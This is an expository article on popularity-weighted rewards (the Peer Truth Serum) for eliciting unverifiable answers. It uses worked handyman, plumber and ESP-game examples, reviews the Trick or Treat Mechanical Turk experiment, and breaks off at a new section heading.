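# Popularity-weighted rewards: paying more for agreement on rare answers when no answer can be checked

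## Paying people to match a peer when answers cannot be checked

Popularity-weighted rewards are a way to pay people for information that the payer cannot check. The payer compares each person's answer with that of someone else who did the same task, pays only when the two agree, and pays more for agreement on a rare answer than on a common one. Such rules are part of peer prediction, also called information elicitation without verification, a field between economics and computer science. Researchers in this field study how to give people a reason to be careful and honest when the only evidence about an answer is other people's answers.

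The requester is the party who wants the information. It may be a website that gathers product ratings, an agency that maps pollution from privately owned sensors, or a firm that has online workers count the objects in photographs. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, treat these as one problem, in which the requester wants to learn about something that only people outside its control can observe. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, add three more examples: conference committees that rank submitted papers, students who assess one another's work, and people who compare the responses of language models.

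*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives several reasons why a requester may be unable to check an answer. There may be no fact to check against, as with the "quality" of a product. The informant may be the only person who knows the fact, as when a machine's owner knows how often it breaks down. The outcome may depend on the report itself. For example, if a member of an admissions committee can veto a candidate, the decision will always agree with her "no". Or the truth may come out years later, too late to base pay on it.

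When answers can't be checked, people have reason to put in little effort, because forming an opinion takes time and the benefit goes to others. Some raters also soften a bad review out of kindness or fear of retaliation. At Slashdot, a news site where users earned "karma" points for moderating comments, staff noticed ratings arriving faster than anyone could have read the comments, which they called "vote dumping". Payment is not always necessary, though. Miller and colleagues note that unpaid users of the auction site eBay left feedback on more than half of a large sample of transactions.

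Motivating honest answers is easier when the requester can verify some of them. Proper scoring rules pay a person according to the probability she gave to what turned out to be true, and under them an honest forecast earns the most on average, whatever anyone else does. The requester can also mix in a few unmarked tasks with known answers, so that a careless worker risks being caught on any task. Kamble, Marn and colleagues (2018), in *A Truth Serum for Large-Scale Evaluations*, point out that this is impractical when the true answers are subjective or hard to obtain in significant numbers. Slashdot had some users rate the ratings of others, but somebody then has to motivate the second group. The remaining option is to compare the answers with one another.

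### Output agreement and the ESP game

In output agreement, the simplest comparison, two people do the same task separately, and each earns a fixed reward only if their answers match. Its best-known use is the ESP game, which von Ahn and Dabbish described in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* in 2004. They wanted the online game to produce labels for images on the web, which software could not describe at the time.

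The game server pairs strangers at random. Both players see the same image and type words, without seeing each other's guesses, until they have both typed the same word. They then score points and move on to the next image, and they earn a bonus if they agree on fifteen images in two and a half minutes. The players are told only to type what their partner is typing, not to describe the image. But since the image is all they have in common, a word about it is the easiest way to match.

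In the game's first four months, 13,630 players produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. To test the labels, von Ahn and Dabbish showed twenty images, each with its first six labels, to fifteen people who had never played. On average, these judges said they would use 5.1 of the six words to describe the image to someone who could not see it, and they found only 0.1 words per image that had nothing to do with it. The test was small, and the players wanted points and amusement rather than wages, but it shows that rewarding agreement alone can yield useful answers.

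Von Ahn and Dabbish also saw that a large group of players could cheat by using a website to agree to type "a" for every image, so that they would always match each other. Random pairing makes it unlikely that two of them meet. If the average time to agreement suddenly drops, the operators can pair players with recordings of earlier games, where typing "a" would not produce a match.

A milder version of this problem can arise without collusion. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) gives the example of a player who recognises a woodcock in the picture but types "bird" because the partner may not know the species. The game partly addressed this with taboo words. Once a pair had agreed on a word for an image, later pairs could not use it for that image and had to look for something more specific. In effect, a taboo cuts the reward for an obvious answer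 to zero. Popularity-weighted rewards only reduce it, by more for more common answers, so they also suit questions with two possible answers, where banning one would leave only the other.

### Signals, beliefs and equilibria

A person's *signal* is what she privately observes or concludes about a task, and her *report* is what she submits. In the woodcock example, the player's signal is "woodcock" and the report is "bird". The requester sees only reports. A *peer* is another person who did the same task and whose report the requester compares with hers.

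A person's *prior* belief is how likely she thinks each answer is before doing the task. Her own signal then changes what she expects of others, and the revised probabilities are her *posterior* belief. For instance, a diner who waited forty minutes for a table will think long waits at that restaurant more likely for other diners too. Faltings and colleagues assume that everyone starts from the same prior but that each person's posterior is private, since two people may weigh the same experience differently.

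The *expected reward* of a report is the average of the possible payments, each weighted by its probability under the posterior. If a match pays 1 and a person thinks there is a 70% chance that the peer will report "yes", reporting "yes" has an expected reward of 0.7. Most of the theory assumes that people are *risk-neutral*, meaning that they care about this average and not about how much the payments vary. A risk-neutral person values a certain payment of 1 the same as an even chance of 2 or nothing.

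Each person's pay depends on the other's report, so each has to consider how the other will behave. An *equilibrium* (Bayes-Nash equilibrium) is a set of reporting strategies, one for each person, in which nobody can raise her expected reward by changing only her own. In a *truthful equilibrium* everyone reports her signal, because honesty is each person's best choice if everyone else is honest. In an *uninformative equilibrium* the reports do not depend on the signals, as when everyone types "a".

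If everyone else's reports ignore what they saw, a person's own signal doesn't help her predict those reports, so she has no reason to use it. Waggoner and Chen proved that, under very weak conditions, every mechanism without verification has such an uninformative equilibrium. A designer can still influence how much this equilibrium pays compared with honesty, and much of the work on payment rules concerns that comparison.

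A truthful equilibrium is also not enough by itself, because a requester can get one by paying everyone the same fee regardless of the answer. Nobody then gains or loses by lying. Kamble and colleagues therefore want the equilibrium to be *strict*, meaning that anyone who departs from honesty expects to earn less. They also want honest reporting to earn more, by a definite margin, than any report made without regard to the signal. The requester can then multiply all the rewards until that margin covers the effort of doing the task.

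The peer-prediction method of Miller and colleagues (*Management Science*, 2005) gives people a strict incentive to be honest without rewarding agreement as such. The requester uses a person's report to calculate what someone with that signal should expect the peer to report, then scores this forecast against the peer's actual report with a proper scoring rule. In their worked example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one pleases 85% of raters and a bad one 45%. A disappointed rater still puts the chance that the next rater was pleased at 54%, so a plain reward for matching would lead her to claim that she was pleased too. Peer prediction would turn that claim into a forecast of 71%, which she knows is too high. With a logarithmic scoring rule, the honest report earns her −0.69 on average and the false one −0.75, and the requester can add a constant to make the payments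 positive.

The requester must know the prior and how often each kind of product produces each signal. Raters must also agree with the posterior that the requester computes for them, and Faltings and colleagues write that they know of no setting where a common posterior is a reasonable assumption. Output agreement needs none of these numbers, which is much of its appeal. Popularity weighting also pays only when answers match, and differs from output agreement only in how much it pays.

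### The handyman example

Kamble and colleagues illustrate their model with a platform for hiring handymen. After each appointment, the platform asks the customer whether the handyman came on time, "yes" or "no", and cannot check the answer. Each handyman is either punctual, arriving on time for 95% of his appointments, or unpunctual, arriving on time for 50%. Kamble and colleagues don't specify how common each type is, so we assume here that half of all handymen are punctual, and that customers know these figures but not which type they hired.

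A customer and her peer hired the same handyman on different days, so they can both be honest and still disagree, unlike two workers who count the objects in one photograph. Given the handyman's type, their experiences are independent, like two tosses of the same coin. But neither customer knows the type, so each can use her own experience to infer something about it, and so about what the other probably saw. The example also assumes that all customers mean the same thing by "on time". For a question such as whether someone liked a film, one person's answer may be a poor guide to the next person's, which leaves little basis for comparing them.

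The chance that a customer saw "yes" is the average over the two types:

Pr(yes) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.475 + 0.25 = 0.725

Pr(no) = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.025 + 0.25 = 0.275

For two customers of the same handyman, each type contributes the product of two equal chances. A punctual man gives two "yes" signals with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, an unpunctual one with probability 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25, and similarly for "no":

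Pr(both yes) = 0.5 × 0.9025 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.57625

Pr(both no) = 0.5 × 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.12625

The remaining 0.2975 is the chance that the two saw different things, split evenly between the two orders (0.14875 each). So even if everyone is honest, about three pairs in ten disagree.

The posteriors follow by division. To find how likely the peer is to have seen "no" given that the customer did, take the probability that both saw "no" and divide it by the probability that the customer did:

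Pr(peer no | I saw no) = 0.12625 / 0.275 = 0.459

Pr(peer yes | I saw yes) = 0.57625 / 0.725 = 0.795

We can get the same figures by considering the handyman's type. Punctual handymen account for only 0.025 of the 0.275 probability of a "no", so a customer who was kept waiting believes there is a 10 in 11 chance that her handyman is unpunctual. But even an unpunctual handyman is on time for half of his appointments, so her belief that the peer saw "no" stays below one half.

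| | Peer saw "yes" | Peer saw "no" | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the customer saw "yes" and … | 0.57625 | 0.14875 | 0.725 |
| Probability that the customer saw "no" and … | 0.14875 | 0.12625 | 0.275 |
| Customer's belief after seeing "yes" | 0.795 | 0.205 | 1 |
| Customer's belief after seeing "no" | 0.541 | 0.459 | 1 |

A customer whose handyman came late therefore still thinks the peer is more likely to have seen "yes" than "no", with a probability of 54.1%. But her experience has raised her estimate of the chance that the peer saw "no" from 27.5% to 45.9%, a factor of about 1.67. Seeing "yes" herself would have raised her estimate of the chance that the peer saw "yes" only from 72.5% to 79.5%, a factor of 1.10.

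## Why a flat reward for matching leads to one common answer

Suppose the platform in the handyman example uses output agreement and pays 1 for a match. A customer who saw "no" then gains by lying, even if all the others are honest. This problem depends on what people believe about their peers and does not arise for every question. Customers as a group also earn more by all giving the same answer than by all telling the truth, on any question where honest people sometimes disagree.

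If her peer is honest, a customer whose handyman came late expects a reward of 0.541 for saying "yes" and 0.459 for saying "no", so she does better by lying. A customer whose handyman was punctual also does better by saying "yes", so "yes" is the best answer in both cases when peers are honest. The platform therefore never learns about the late arrivals.

### The self-dominating condition

Faltings and colleagues call a person's beliefs *self-dominating* if, whatever she saw, she thinks that her peer most probably saw the same:

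Pr(peer x | I saw x) > Pr(peer y | I saw x) for every other answer y

Suppose a match under output agreement pays C and the peer is honest. A person who saw x and reports y earns C only when the peer saw y, so her expected reward is C × Pr(peer y | I saw x). She therefore does best by reporting the answer she thinks the peer is most likely to give. If her beliefs are self-dominating, that answer is x after every signal x. Otherwise, there is some signal after which another answer does at least as well as the honest one. A larger payment does not change the comparison, because C multiplies every option equally.

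The condition has no other requirements, so people can start from different priors. Faltings and colleagues expect it to hold when people observe the same thing, such as the temperature at one place and time or the number of customers in a restaurant at a given moment. They expect it to fail when a buyer is dissatisfied with a product that has an excellent reputation, because she may conclude that she received a bad sample and that most buyers are happy.

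With two possible answers, a flat reward encourages honesty only if each person thinks the peer is more than 50% likely to give the same answer as her. The customer who saw "no" doesn't think so, and no other mix of handymen would change that, because even the unpunctual ones are late only half the time. Her experience does raise her estimate of the chance that the peer will answer "no", and popularity-weighted rules need only a form of this increase, called the self-predicting condition.

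*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) gives an example about a plumber in which the self-dominating condition holds. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of their clients and bad ones 15%, and a client believes there is an 80% chance that hers is good. After good work, she believes another client will be satisfied with probability 0.87. After bad work, she believes another client will be dissatisfied with probability 0.61. Both probabilities exceed one half, so under a flat reward she does best by reporting honestly if other clients do too. The difference from the handyman is that bad plumbers do bad work most of the time.

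### Why a larger reward does not buy effort

Output agreement also gives the handyman's customers no reason to make an effort. A customer who always says "yes", without trying to remember when the handyman arrived, matches an honest peer whenever the peer saw "yes", and so earns 0.725 on average. An honest customer matches an honest peer with probability 0.57625 + 0.12625 = 0.7025. The *effort margin* is the expected reward for working and reporting honestly minus the expected reward for the best guess made without working, when others are honest. Here it is −0.0225, before accounting for the effort of working. If the platform pays 100 for a match instead of 1, the margin becomes −2.25.

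Two honest clients of the plumber agree with probability 0.805, while a client who always reports good work matches an honest peer with probability 0.75, so the effort margin is 0.055. If judging the work properly costs a client a dollar's worth of effort, a reward of a little over $18 per match makes the effort worthwhile, provided the other clients are honest.

Fining people who disagree would not help with the handyman's customers. If a match pays 1 and a mismatch costs p, the expected payment is (1 + p) × Pr(match) − p, which is still highest for whichever report is most likely to match. A fine lowers everyone's pay and may keep away people who expect to match rarely, but those who stay still do best by saying "yes". In *Dwelling on the Negative*, Witkowski, Bachrach and colleagues study output agreement with such negative payments, for people who rank two objects, find effort costly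 and differ in how often they can identify the correct ranking.

### When everyone gives the same answer

If all customers say "yes", they always match and each earns 1, compared with 0.7025 if all are honest. A customer who says "no" while the others say "yes" matches nobody and earns nothing, so everyone saying "yes" is an equilibrium. Honesty is also an equilibrium for the plumber's clients, but it earns each of them 0.805, and each would earn 1 if they all always reported good work.

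Jurca and Faltings call this the simplest lying equilibrium. They argue that any real product or service has occasional defects, so honest reports sometimes disagree, whereas people who all give the same fixed answer always match. They had already shown in 2005 that the problem goes beyond flat rewards. For a yes-or-no question, any payment rule that compares each report with a single peer's and makes honesty an equilibrium also has a dishonest equilibrium that pays more.

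When seeing an answer makes the same answer more likely for others, honesty is an equilibrium only if agreeing with the peer pays more than disagreeing, whichever of the two answers the peer gives. Honest people sometimes disagree, so their average payment is less than the larger of the two payments for a match. If everyone always gives the answer with the larger payment, everyone earns it every time.

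People can settle on a common answer without planning it together. Suppose a share q of the plumber's clients always report good work and the rest are honest. A dissatisfied client who says so matches with probability 0.61(1 − q). If she claims to be satisfied, she matches with probability q + 0.39(1 − q), which is larger once q exceeds about 0.18. Beyond that point, honesty is unprofitable for dissatisfied clients, and each one who gives it up increases the others' incentive to do the same.

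In *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes model this kind of learning in a population where strategies that earn more become more common. They measure the range of starting points that leads to each equilibrium, and find that the useful equilibria are less robust under output agreement than under rules that compare reports across several tasks.

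Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, describe a drift that starts even when everyone follows the instructions. Their raters see more than they can report. A grader forms a detailed impression of an essay but may only call it "high" or "low". In their example, each grader's impression is the sum of the essay's quality and a personal error, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the teacher asks for "high" whenever the impression exceeds 0.1. The usual analysis assumes that a grader knows only whether her impression is above or below 0.1. Her beliefs are then self-dominating, meaning she thinks her peer is probably on the same side as she is. A "high" grader thinks her peer is "high" with probability 0.64, and a "low" grader thinks her peer is "low" with probability 0.69.

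But a grader whose impression is 0.11, just above the line, expects the peer's impression to be closer to the average. She puts the chance that it exceeds 0.1 at about 48%, so she should report "low". If graders like her do so, the effective line rises, say to 0.13, and those just above the new line have the same reason to report "low". Eventually everyone reports "low" about every essay. If the teacher had set the line below zero, everyone would end up reporting "high".

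Only a line at exactly zero is stable, and any small error sets off the drift. This result depends on the bell curve, and Frongillo and colleagues note that distributions with several peaks can have stable lines in between. It still shows that testing the self-dominating condition on the answers alone can be too optimistic, because the people closest to the line have the weakest reason to be honest.

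### Output agreement elicits common knowledge

Waggoner and Chen argue that output agreement elicits common knowledge. A fact is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Suppose it is common knowledge between two players that both can tell dogs from other animals. Then whenever a picture shows a dog, that fact is also common knowledge. If one of them cannot recognise a dachshund, the fact that the dog is a dachshund is not common knowledge, however sure the other player is.

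Waggoner and Chen prove that for any question, output agreement has a strict equilibrium in which both players give the correct answer according to their common knowledge. Since both use the same information, they reach the same answer, and either would lose by changing it. This may be good enough for labelling pictures, because "dog" is a useful label. But each of the handyman's customers knows only her own experience, which doesn't rule out either experience for her peer. They share only the prior, which makes "yes" more likely, so in the common-knowledge equilibrium everyone says "yes".

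No other rule can guarantee more without assumptions about what people know. Waggoner and Chen prove this with the example of a well-informed player whose peers receive the same information whatever she sees. Their reports cannot depend on her signal, so the same report pays her best for every signal she might receive. A rule can therefore reward private knowledge only if other people's signals are at least slightly related to it.

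Without the players' signals, a payment rule becomes an ordinary game in which each player picks an answer and the rule sets the payoffs. Every equilibrium of that simpler game is an uninformative equilibrium of the original. Output agreement on a yes-or-no question has three such equilibria: both players say "yes", both say "no", or both toss a fair coin. Tossing coins is unattractive because it pays each player only 0.5 on average, less than honest customers earn, but both fixed answers are attractive because they pay 1.

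Careful reasoning about the other player can also lead to a fixed answer that both know to be wrong. In Waggoner and Chen's example, two players, whom we can call Amanda and Ben, must say whether a hidden shape is a star or a triangle. There are three cases:

- With probability 0.40 it is a star. Amanda knows this, but Ben cannot tell.
- With probability 0.35 it is a triangle that Amanda recognises and Ben does not.
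- With probability 0.25 it is a triangle that both recognise.

When Ben is unsure, he thinks a star is slightly more likely (0.40 / 0.75, or 53%), so he says "star" if he is honest. When Amanda sees a triangle, she puts the chance that Ben is unsure at 0.35 / 0.60, or 58%, so she says "star" too. Ben can work this out, so he says "star" even when he recognises a triangle. Both therefore always say "star", although the shape is a triangle 60% of the time. Waggoner and Chen show that the same reasoning can produce an answer that is almost always false. The result is better for some questions. When players report the mean of a quantity, such as the expected number of cells in a microscope image, and are penalised by the square of the difference between their answers, repeating this reasoning leads them to the mean implied by their common knowledge.

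### The "trick or treat" experiment

Real people may not reason like this. Miller and colleagues had argued that honesty would stand out as the natural equilibrium, since raters can seldom communicate and many prefer to tell the truth. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Trick or Treat* on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. In the main experiment, 1,988 American workers played 861 games.

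The players played the part of children collecting sweets on Halloween. In each round the computer chose one of two houses with equal probability. House A gave out M&M's 20% of the time and house B 70% of the time, and otherwise they gave gummy bears. Each player secretly received one sweet from the chosen house, without knowing which house it was, and then reported the kind of sweet to a clown. The instructions explained that players could claim either kind and that the clown could not check. Players could not talk to one another, but between rounds they saw a summary of what the others had claimed. Each player earned $1 plus a bonus equal to their average reward per round.

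These numbers satisfy the self-dominating condition. A player with M&M's expects another player to have them too with probability 0.59, and for gummy bears the probability is 0.66. Under a flat reward, a player therefore does best by answering honestly when the others do, so the experiment isolates the collective problem.

Gao and colleagues ran four treatments with peer payments and one with constant pay. Treatments 1 and 2 compared each player's claim with that of one randomly chosen partner. Treatment 1 paid more for a match on M&M's than on gummy bears. Treatment 2 was in effect output agreement, paying $1.50 for a match and $0.10 otherwise. Treatments 3 and 4 used the claims of all three partners to make unanimity unattractive. In treatment 3, a player could gain by leaving a unanimous group, and in treatment 4, a unanimous group earned almost nothing.

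| Treatment | Players, rounds | Games analysed | Expected reward if all are honest | Reward if all claim the same | Average reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 20 | 103 | $0.91 | $1.50 (M&M's), $1.20 (gummy bears) | $1.13 |
| 2 | 3, 20 | 104 | $0.98 | $1.50 | $1.05 |
| 3 | 4, 20 | 103 | $0.90 | $0.80 | $0.87 |
| 4 | 4, 30 | 103 | $0.50 | $0.15 | $0.57 |
| 5 (constant pay) | 1, 20 | 411 | $0.90 | $0.90 | $0.90 |

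A single claim is not enough to identify a player's strategy, because someone who has gummy bears and says so may be honest or may say "gummy bears" every time. Gao and colleagues therefore used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for inferring an unseen state from a sequence of visible actions. The state was the player's strategy, meaning how often she would claim M&M's after receiving each kind of sweet, and it could change between rounds. They fitted four strategies per treatment and worked out each player's most likely sequence of strategies. Most of the fitted strategies were close to honesty or to always making the same claim, and players kept to one for about ten rounds on average. A simpler check, finding the round after which all of a group's claims fitted one equilibrium, gave almost identical results.

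In treatment 1, the share of games in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%. A third of the players used that strategy throughout, and another third switched to it. In treatment 2, 36% of games ended with everyone claiming gummy bears. Always claiming either sweet paid the same, but players said in the exit survey that they had settled on gummy bears because they were more common (55%). About a third of players began treatment 2 honestly, twice as many as in treatment 1, but no more than about 5% of games in either treatment ended with everyone honest.

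Making unanimity unattractive stopped people from coordinating but did not make them honest. In treatment 3, fewer than 5% of games settled on the remaining fixed pattern, in which three players make one claim and the fourth makes the other. In treatment 4, fewer than 2% of games became unanimous. No game in either treatment reached the truthful equilibrium. More than half of the players in treatment 3 used a strategy close to random claims, perhaps because they did not understand the payment table.

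With constant pay, two thirds of the players were honest in every round. Gao and colleagues suggest that honesty was easiest when pay didn't depend on what players claimed, and that peer payments prompted them to look for a better strategy. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) calls it a valid concern that such payments could make otherwise truthful people strategic.

Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, raise two objections to generalizing the result to all peer payments. Reporting a sweet takes almost no effort, so laziness was not a problem under constant pay. The players also saw the payments but were not told about the truthful equilibrium, whereas a real surveyor would encourage honest answers. Gao and colleagues accept the point about effort and propose testing tasks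 where answering honestly takes much more effort than guessing.

### Fixed partners and anonymous workers

Each group in the experiment stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds and could see its own history. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, attributes the outcome to this repeated play, which let the players learn to coordinate. Someone who rates a handyman once and never learns what her peer said cannot learn to coordinate this way. Gao and colleagues also note that a repeated game can have equilibria in which players behave in ways that would make no sense in a single round. They suggest shuffling the players between rounds to remove this effect.

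Small groups also switch easily to one common answer. In treatment 2, a player with M&M's should switch to gummy bears once more than about 15% of her possible partners always claim gummy bears. If she has only two possible partners, a single player who always does so makes up half of them. On a large platform, about 15% of all workers would have to behave this way before the others would earn more by switching.

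The experiment shows that strangers can find a profitable common answer without speaking, and that removing this answer does not by itself produce honesty. It does not show how often a large crowd of one-time raters would do the same. Still, some of the behaviour did not depend on repetition, since a third of the players in treatment 1 claimed M&M's from the start, before seeing what anyone else did. Online workers are also not fully isolated. Gao and colleagues found that Mechanical Turk workers talk constantly on web forums, which the researchers had to watch to keep people from discussing the game.

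Anonymity offers even less protection for a question like the handyman's. A customer who was kept waiting can tell that "yes" is more likely to match just by knowing that most handymen arrive on time, without any partners, history or forum.

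## Dividing the reward by how common the answer is

The Peer Truth Serum (PTS) offsets the advantage that common answers have under a flat reward. It divides the reward for a match by how common the answer is. In its simplest form, a person who reports x earns

1/R(x) if the peer also reports x, and 0 otherwise.

Here R(x), the *answer frequency*, is the share of reports equal to x. The requester fixes or publishes R before people report, so a person's report does not change its own weight.

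Suppose the platform knows, perhaps from an earlier survey, that handymen come late to 27.5% of customers. A match on "yes" then pays 1/0.725, or 1.38, and a match on "no" pays 1/0.275, or 3.64. If the peer is honest, a customer can expect these rewards:

| | Reports "yes" | Reports "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Saw "yes" | 0.795 / 0.725 = 1.10 | 0.205 / 0.275 = 0.75 |
| Saw "no" | 0.541 / 0.725 = 0.75 | 0.459 / 0.275 = 1.67 |
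| Did not pay attention | 0.725 / 0.725 = 1 | 0.275 / 0.275 = 1 |

Honesty now pays best after either experience. A customer who paid no attention earns 1 on average whichever answer she picks, because the reward for a match is inversely proportional to its probability. An honest customer earns 0.725 × 1.10 + 0.275 × 1.67 = 1.25 on average, so the effort margin is 0.25, compared with −0.02 under the flat reward. Multiplying all the rewards by four therefore covers a dollar's worth of effort, which no flat reward could do. Customers would still earn more, 3.64 each, if they all agreed to say "no".

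### From online polls to a general rule

The rule began with questions whose answers can never be checked. In *Incentives for Expressing Opinions in Online Polls*, Jurca and Faltings (2008) consider a poll on whether the American economy would enter a recession if the central bank did not cut interest rates. If the bank does cut them, no later event will settle the question. Participants in their example expect two thirds of the others to say "yes". Someone who foresees a recession raises this estimate to 70%, and someone who doesn't lowers it to 60%. Both still expect a majority for "yes", so both would say "yes" under a flat reward for agreement.

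Jurca and Faltings instead pay for a match on one answer in proportion to the share of people who gave the other. If two thirds say "yes", a match on "yes" pays c/3 and a match on "no" pays 2c/3, where c is a constant. The person who doubts the recession expects 0.4 × 2c/3 = 0.27c for honesty and 0.6 × c/3 = 0.20c for lying. The person who foresees it expects 0.23c for honesty and 0.20c for lying. These payments are proportional to those in PTS, since dividing both by c × R(yes) × R(no) gives 1/R(yes) and 1/R(no).

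With three or more answers there is no single "other answer", so Jurca and Faltings (2011), in *Incentives for Answering Hypothetical Questions*, switched to paying 1/R(x), which works for any number of answers. Faltings, Li and Jurca named the rule in *Eliciting Truthful Measurements from a Community of Sensors*, where they wanted to pay private owners of air-pollution sensors and used the public pollution map as R. In 2017 Faltings and colleagues generalized the rule so that a match pays C/R(x), where C is any positive constant, and the requester may add an amount that depends only on the peer's report. This extra amount cannot affect anyone's choice, because nobody controls what their peer reports. Frongillo and Witkowski (2017), in *A Geometric Perspective on Minimal Peer Prediction*, call the same rule the 1/p mechanism. The rule's designers have since tried it in online polls and in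 tasks where earlier answers bias later ones.

### The self-predicting condition

Each expected reward in the handyman table is an answer's posterior probability divided by its prior probability, which is the factor by which the customer's experience changed that probability. So when R equals the prior, people maximize their expected reward by reporting the answer whose probability rose by the largest factor, even if another answer is still more probable.

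Faltings and colleagues call a person's beliefs *self-predicting* if, whatever she saw, that answer is the one she saw:

Pr(peer x | I saw x) / Pr(peer x) > Pr(peer y | I saw x) / Pr(peer y) for every other answer y

This condition makes honesty an equilibrium almost by definition. Suppose the peer is honest and R equals the prior. A person who saw x and reports y matches the peer with probability Pr(peer y | I saw x), and a match pays 1/Pr(peer y), so her expected reward is the right-hand side of the inequality. If she reports x, her expected reward is the left-hand side, which is larger.

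The proof uses only the order of the factors, not their size. Two customers may therefore differ in how much they conclude from the same late arrival, and the platform does not have to know how much. The peer-prediction method of Miller and colleagues requires that information.

With two possible answers, x and y, the condition holds whenever people's experiences are positively correlated, meaning that seeing x makes it more likely that the peer saw x too. If Pr(peer x | I saw x) is greater than Pr(peer x), then Pr(peer y | I saw x) must be less than Pr(peer y), because the probabilities of x and y sum to 1 both before and after I see x. The factor for x is therefore above 1 and the factor for y is below 1.

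Radanovic and Faltings (2017) show in *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge* that this correlation is always present in models like the handyman's. Let p be the chance that a given type of handyman comes late. The probability of one late arrival is the average of p over the types, and the probability of two is the average of p². The average of p² exceeds the square of the average p whenever p varies, so one late arrival makes another more likely. In the example, the chance of two late arrivals is 0.126, but it would be 0.275² = 0.076 if the two customers' experiences were unrelated. On yes-or-no questions of this kind, PTS with the right R therefore supports honesty for any mix of handymen, as long as the types differ.

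With more answers, the condition holds for people who treat their own experience as one more entry in a tally. Jurca and Faltings (2011) give the example of someone whose prior is equivalent to having seen two a's, two b's and one c. If she now sees a c, her tally becomes two of each, so the probability of c rises from 1/5 to 1/3, a factor of 1.67, while a and b each fall from 2/5 to 1/3, a factor of 0.83. All the other answers fall by the same factor, so only the answer she saw becomes more likely. Statisticians call this Bayesian updating with a Dirichlet prior.

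Jurca and Faltings stated the condition differently in 2011: people who saw x must expect x to be more common than people who saw anything else do. If everyone shares a prior and uses Bayes' rule, this is the same condition. The chance that one person saw x and the other saw y does not depend on who saw which, so

Pr(peer y | I saw x) / Pr(peer y) = Pr(peer x | I saw y) / Pr(peer x).

This is also why both kinds of lie earn 0.75 in the handyman example. In *Eliciting Truthful Information with the Peer Truth Serum*, Faltings, Radanovic and Jurca give a third version of the condition, in which a person's own signal is most likely if the peer saw the same thing. Jurca and Faltings (2008) cite some psychological support for the condition from laboratory experiments in which people overestimated how popular their own choices were.

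### Why the weight must be 1/R(x)

Many other formulas would pay more for rare answers, such as a fixed bonus for each answer below some frequency. Faltings and colleagues prove that none of them makes honesty the best choice across as wide a range of beliefs. They consider rules that compare a person's report with one peer's. They require honesty to be strictly best for everyone whose prior equals R and whose beliefs are self-predicting, however much or little they learn from their signals. The proof has three steps.

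Suppose a signal moves someone's beliefs a tiny fraction e of the way from R towards certainty that the peer saw the same thing. Let D be the expected reward for reporting x minus the expected reward for reporting y, for a person who believes exactly R. For a small enough e, if D were negative, a person who saw x would do better by reporting y, and if D were positive, a person who saw y would do better by reporting x. So D must be zero, and someone who knows only R expects the same reward whatever she reports. Faltings and colleagues call this property *arbitrage-free*.

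The next step shows that the requester can reward only agreement. Suppose that when the peer reports z, a person who reports x earns more than one who reports y, although both disagree with the peer. Suppose also that someone saw x, and that this mainly lowered the probability she assigns to z. Her probabilities for all the other answers rise by almost the same factor, with x rising slightly more, so her beliefs are self-predicting. Under R, the reports x and y earned the same on average. But x earns more than y against z, and z is now less likely, so she does better by reporting y, which contradicts the requirement. If y earned more against z, a person who saw y would have the same reason to report x. Pay for disagreement can therefore depend on the peer's report but not on one's own. With only two answers this step is unnecessary, since there is only one way to disagree with a given peer.

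The formula follows from these two facts. Let g(x) be the extra pay for agreeing on x. Someone who knows only R collects it with probability R(x), so reporting x earns her R(x) × g(x) on average, plus an amount that is the same for every report. Since all her reports must earn the same, R(x) × g(x) must equal a constant C for every x, so g(x) = C/R(x). C must be positive, or someone almost sure of the peer's answer would gain nothing, or even lose, by agreeing with it.

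Frongillo and Witkowski reached the same result independently, using geometry. For a question with three answers, they draw each possible belief about the peer's report as a point in a triangle. A payment rule divides the triangle into three regions according to which report pays best. Under PTS, the regions meet at the point R. Frongillo and Witkowski prove that if the regions fill the triangle and meet at a single interior point, only one rule produces them, apart from changes of scale and added terms that depend only on the peer's report.

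The same theorem shows that output agreement is the only rule that supports honesty for all self-dominating beliefs. PTS is therefore unique only under the self-predicting condition, and its uniqueness does not show that this condition suits a particular task. This uniqueness also requires a rule that works for every self-predicting belief. If the requester knew that everyone put the chance of a match at more than 60% after every signal, several rules would work.

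### Paying for improvements to a forecast

Faltings and colleagues also derive PTS from the requester's interest in accurate information. Suppose the requester publishes R as a forecast of what the next person will see and judges it with the logarithmic scoring rule. If the next person sees x, the forecast scores log R(x), so it scores higher if it assigned x a higher probability.

Each new report changes the forecast slightly. If t people have already reported, one more report of x moves R a fraction e = 1/(t + 1) of the way towards x. The share of x grows by a factor of 1 + e × (1/R(x) − 1), and every other share shrinks by a factor of 1 − e. For small e, the forecast's score therefore changes by approximately

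e × (1/R(x) − 1) if the next person sees x, and −e otherwise.

This equals e × (PTS reward − 1). For example, after about 1,000 reports on the handymen, one more "no" improves the score by about 0.0026 if the next customer also saw "no", and worsens it by 0.001 if she saw "yes". The requester never learns what the next customer saw, so uses the peer's report instead. If the peer is honest, PTS pays people in proportion to how much their reports improve the published forecast, plus a constant.

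The result depends on the scoring rule. With the quadratic rule, another proper scoring rule, the same derivation leads to a reward for the answer whose probability rose by the most percentage points rather than by the largest factor. Honest reporting then requires a different condition on beliefs.

### A diner who exaggerates

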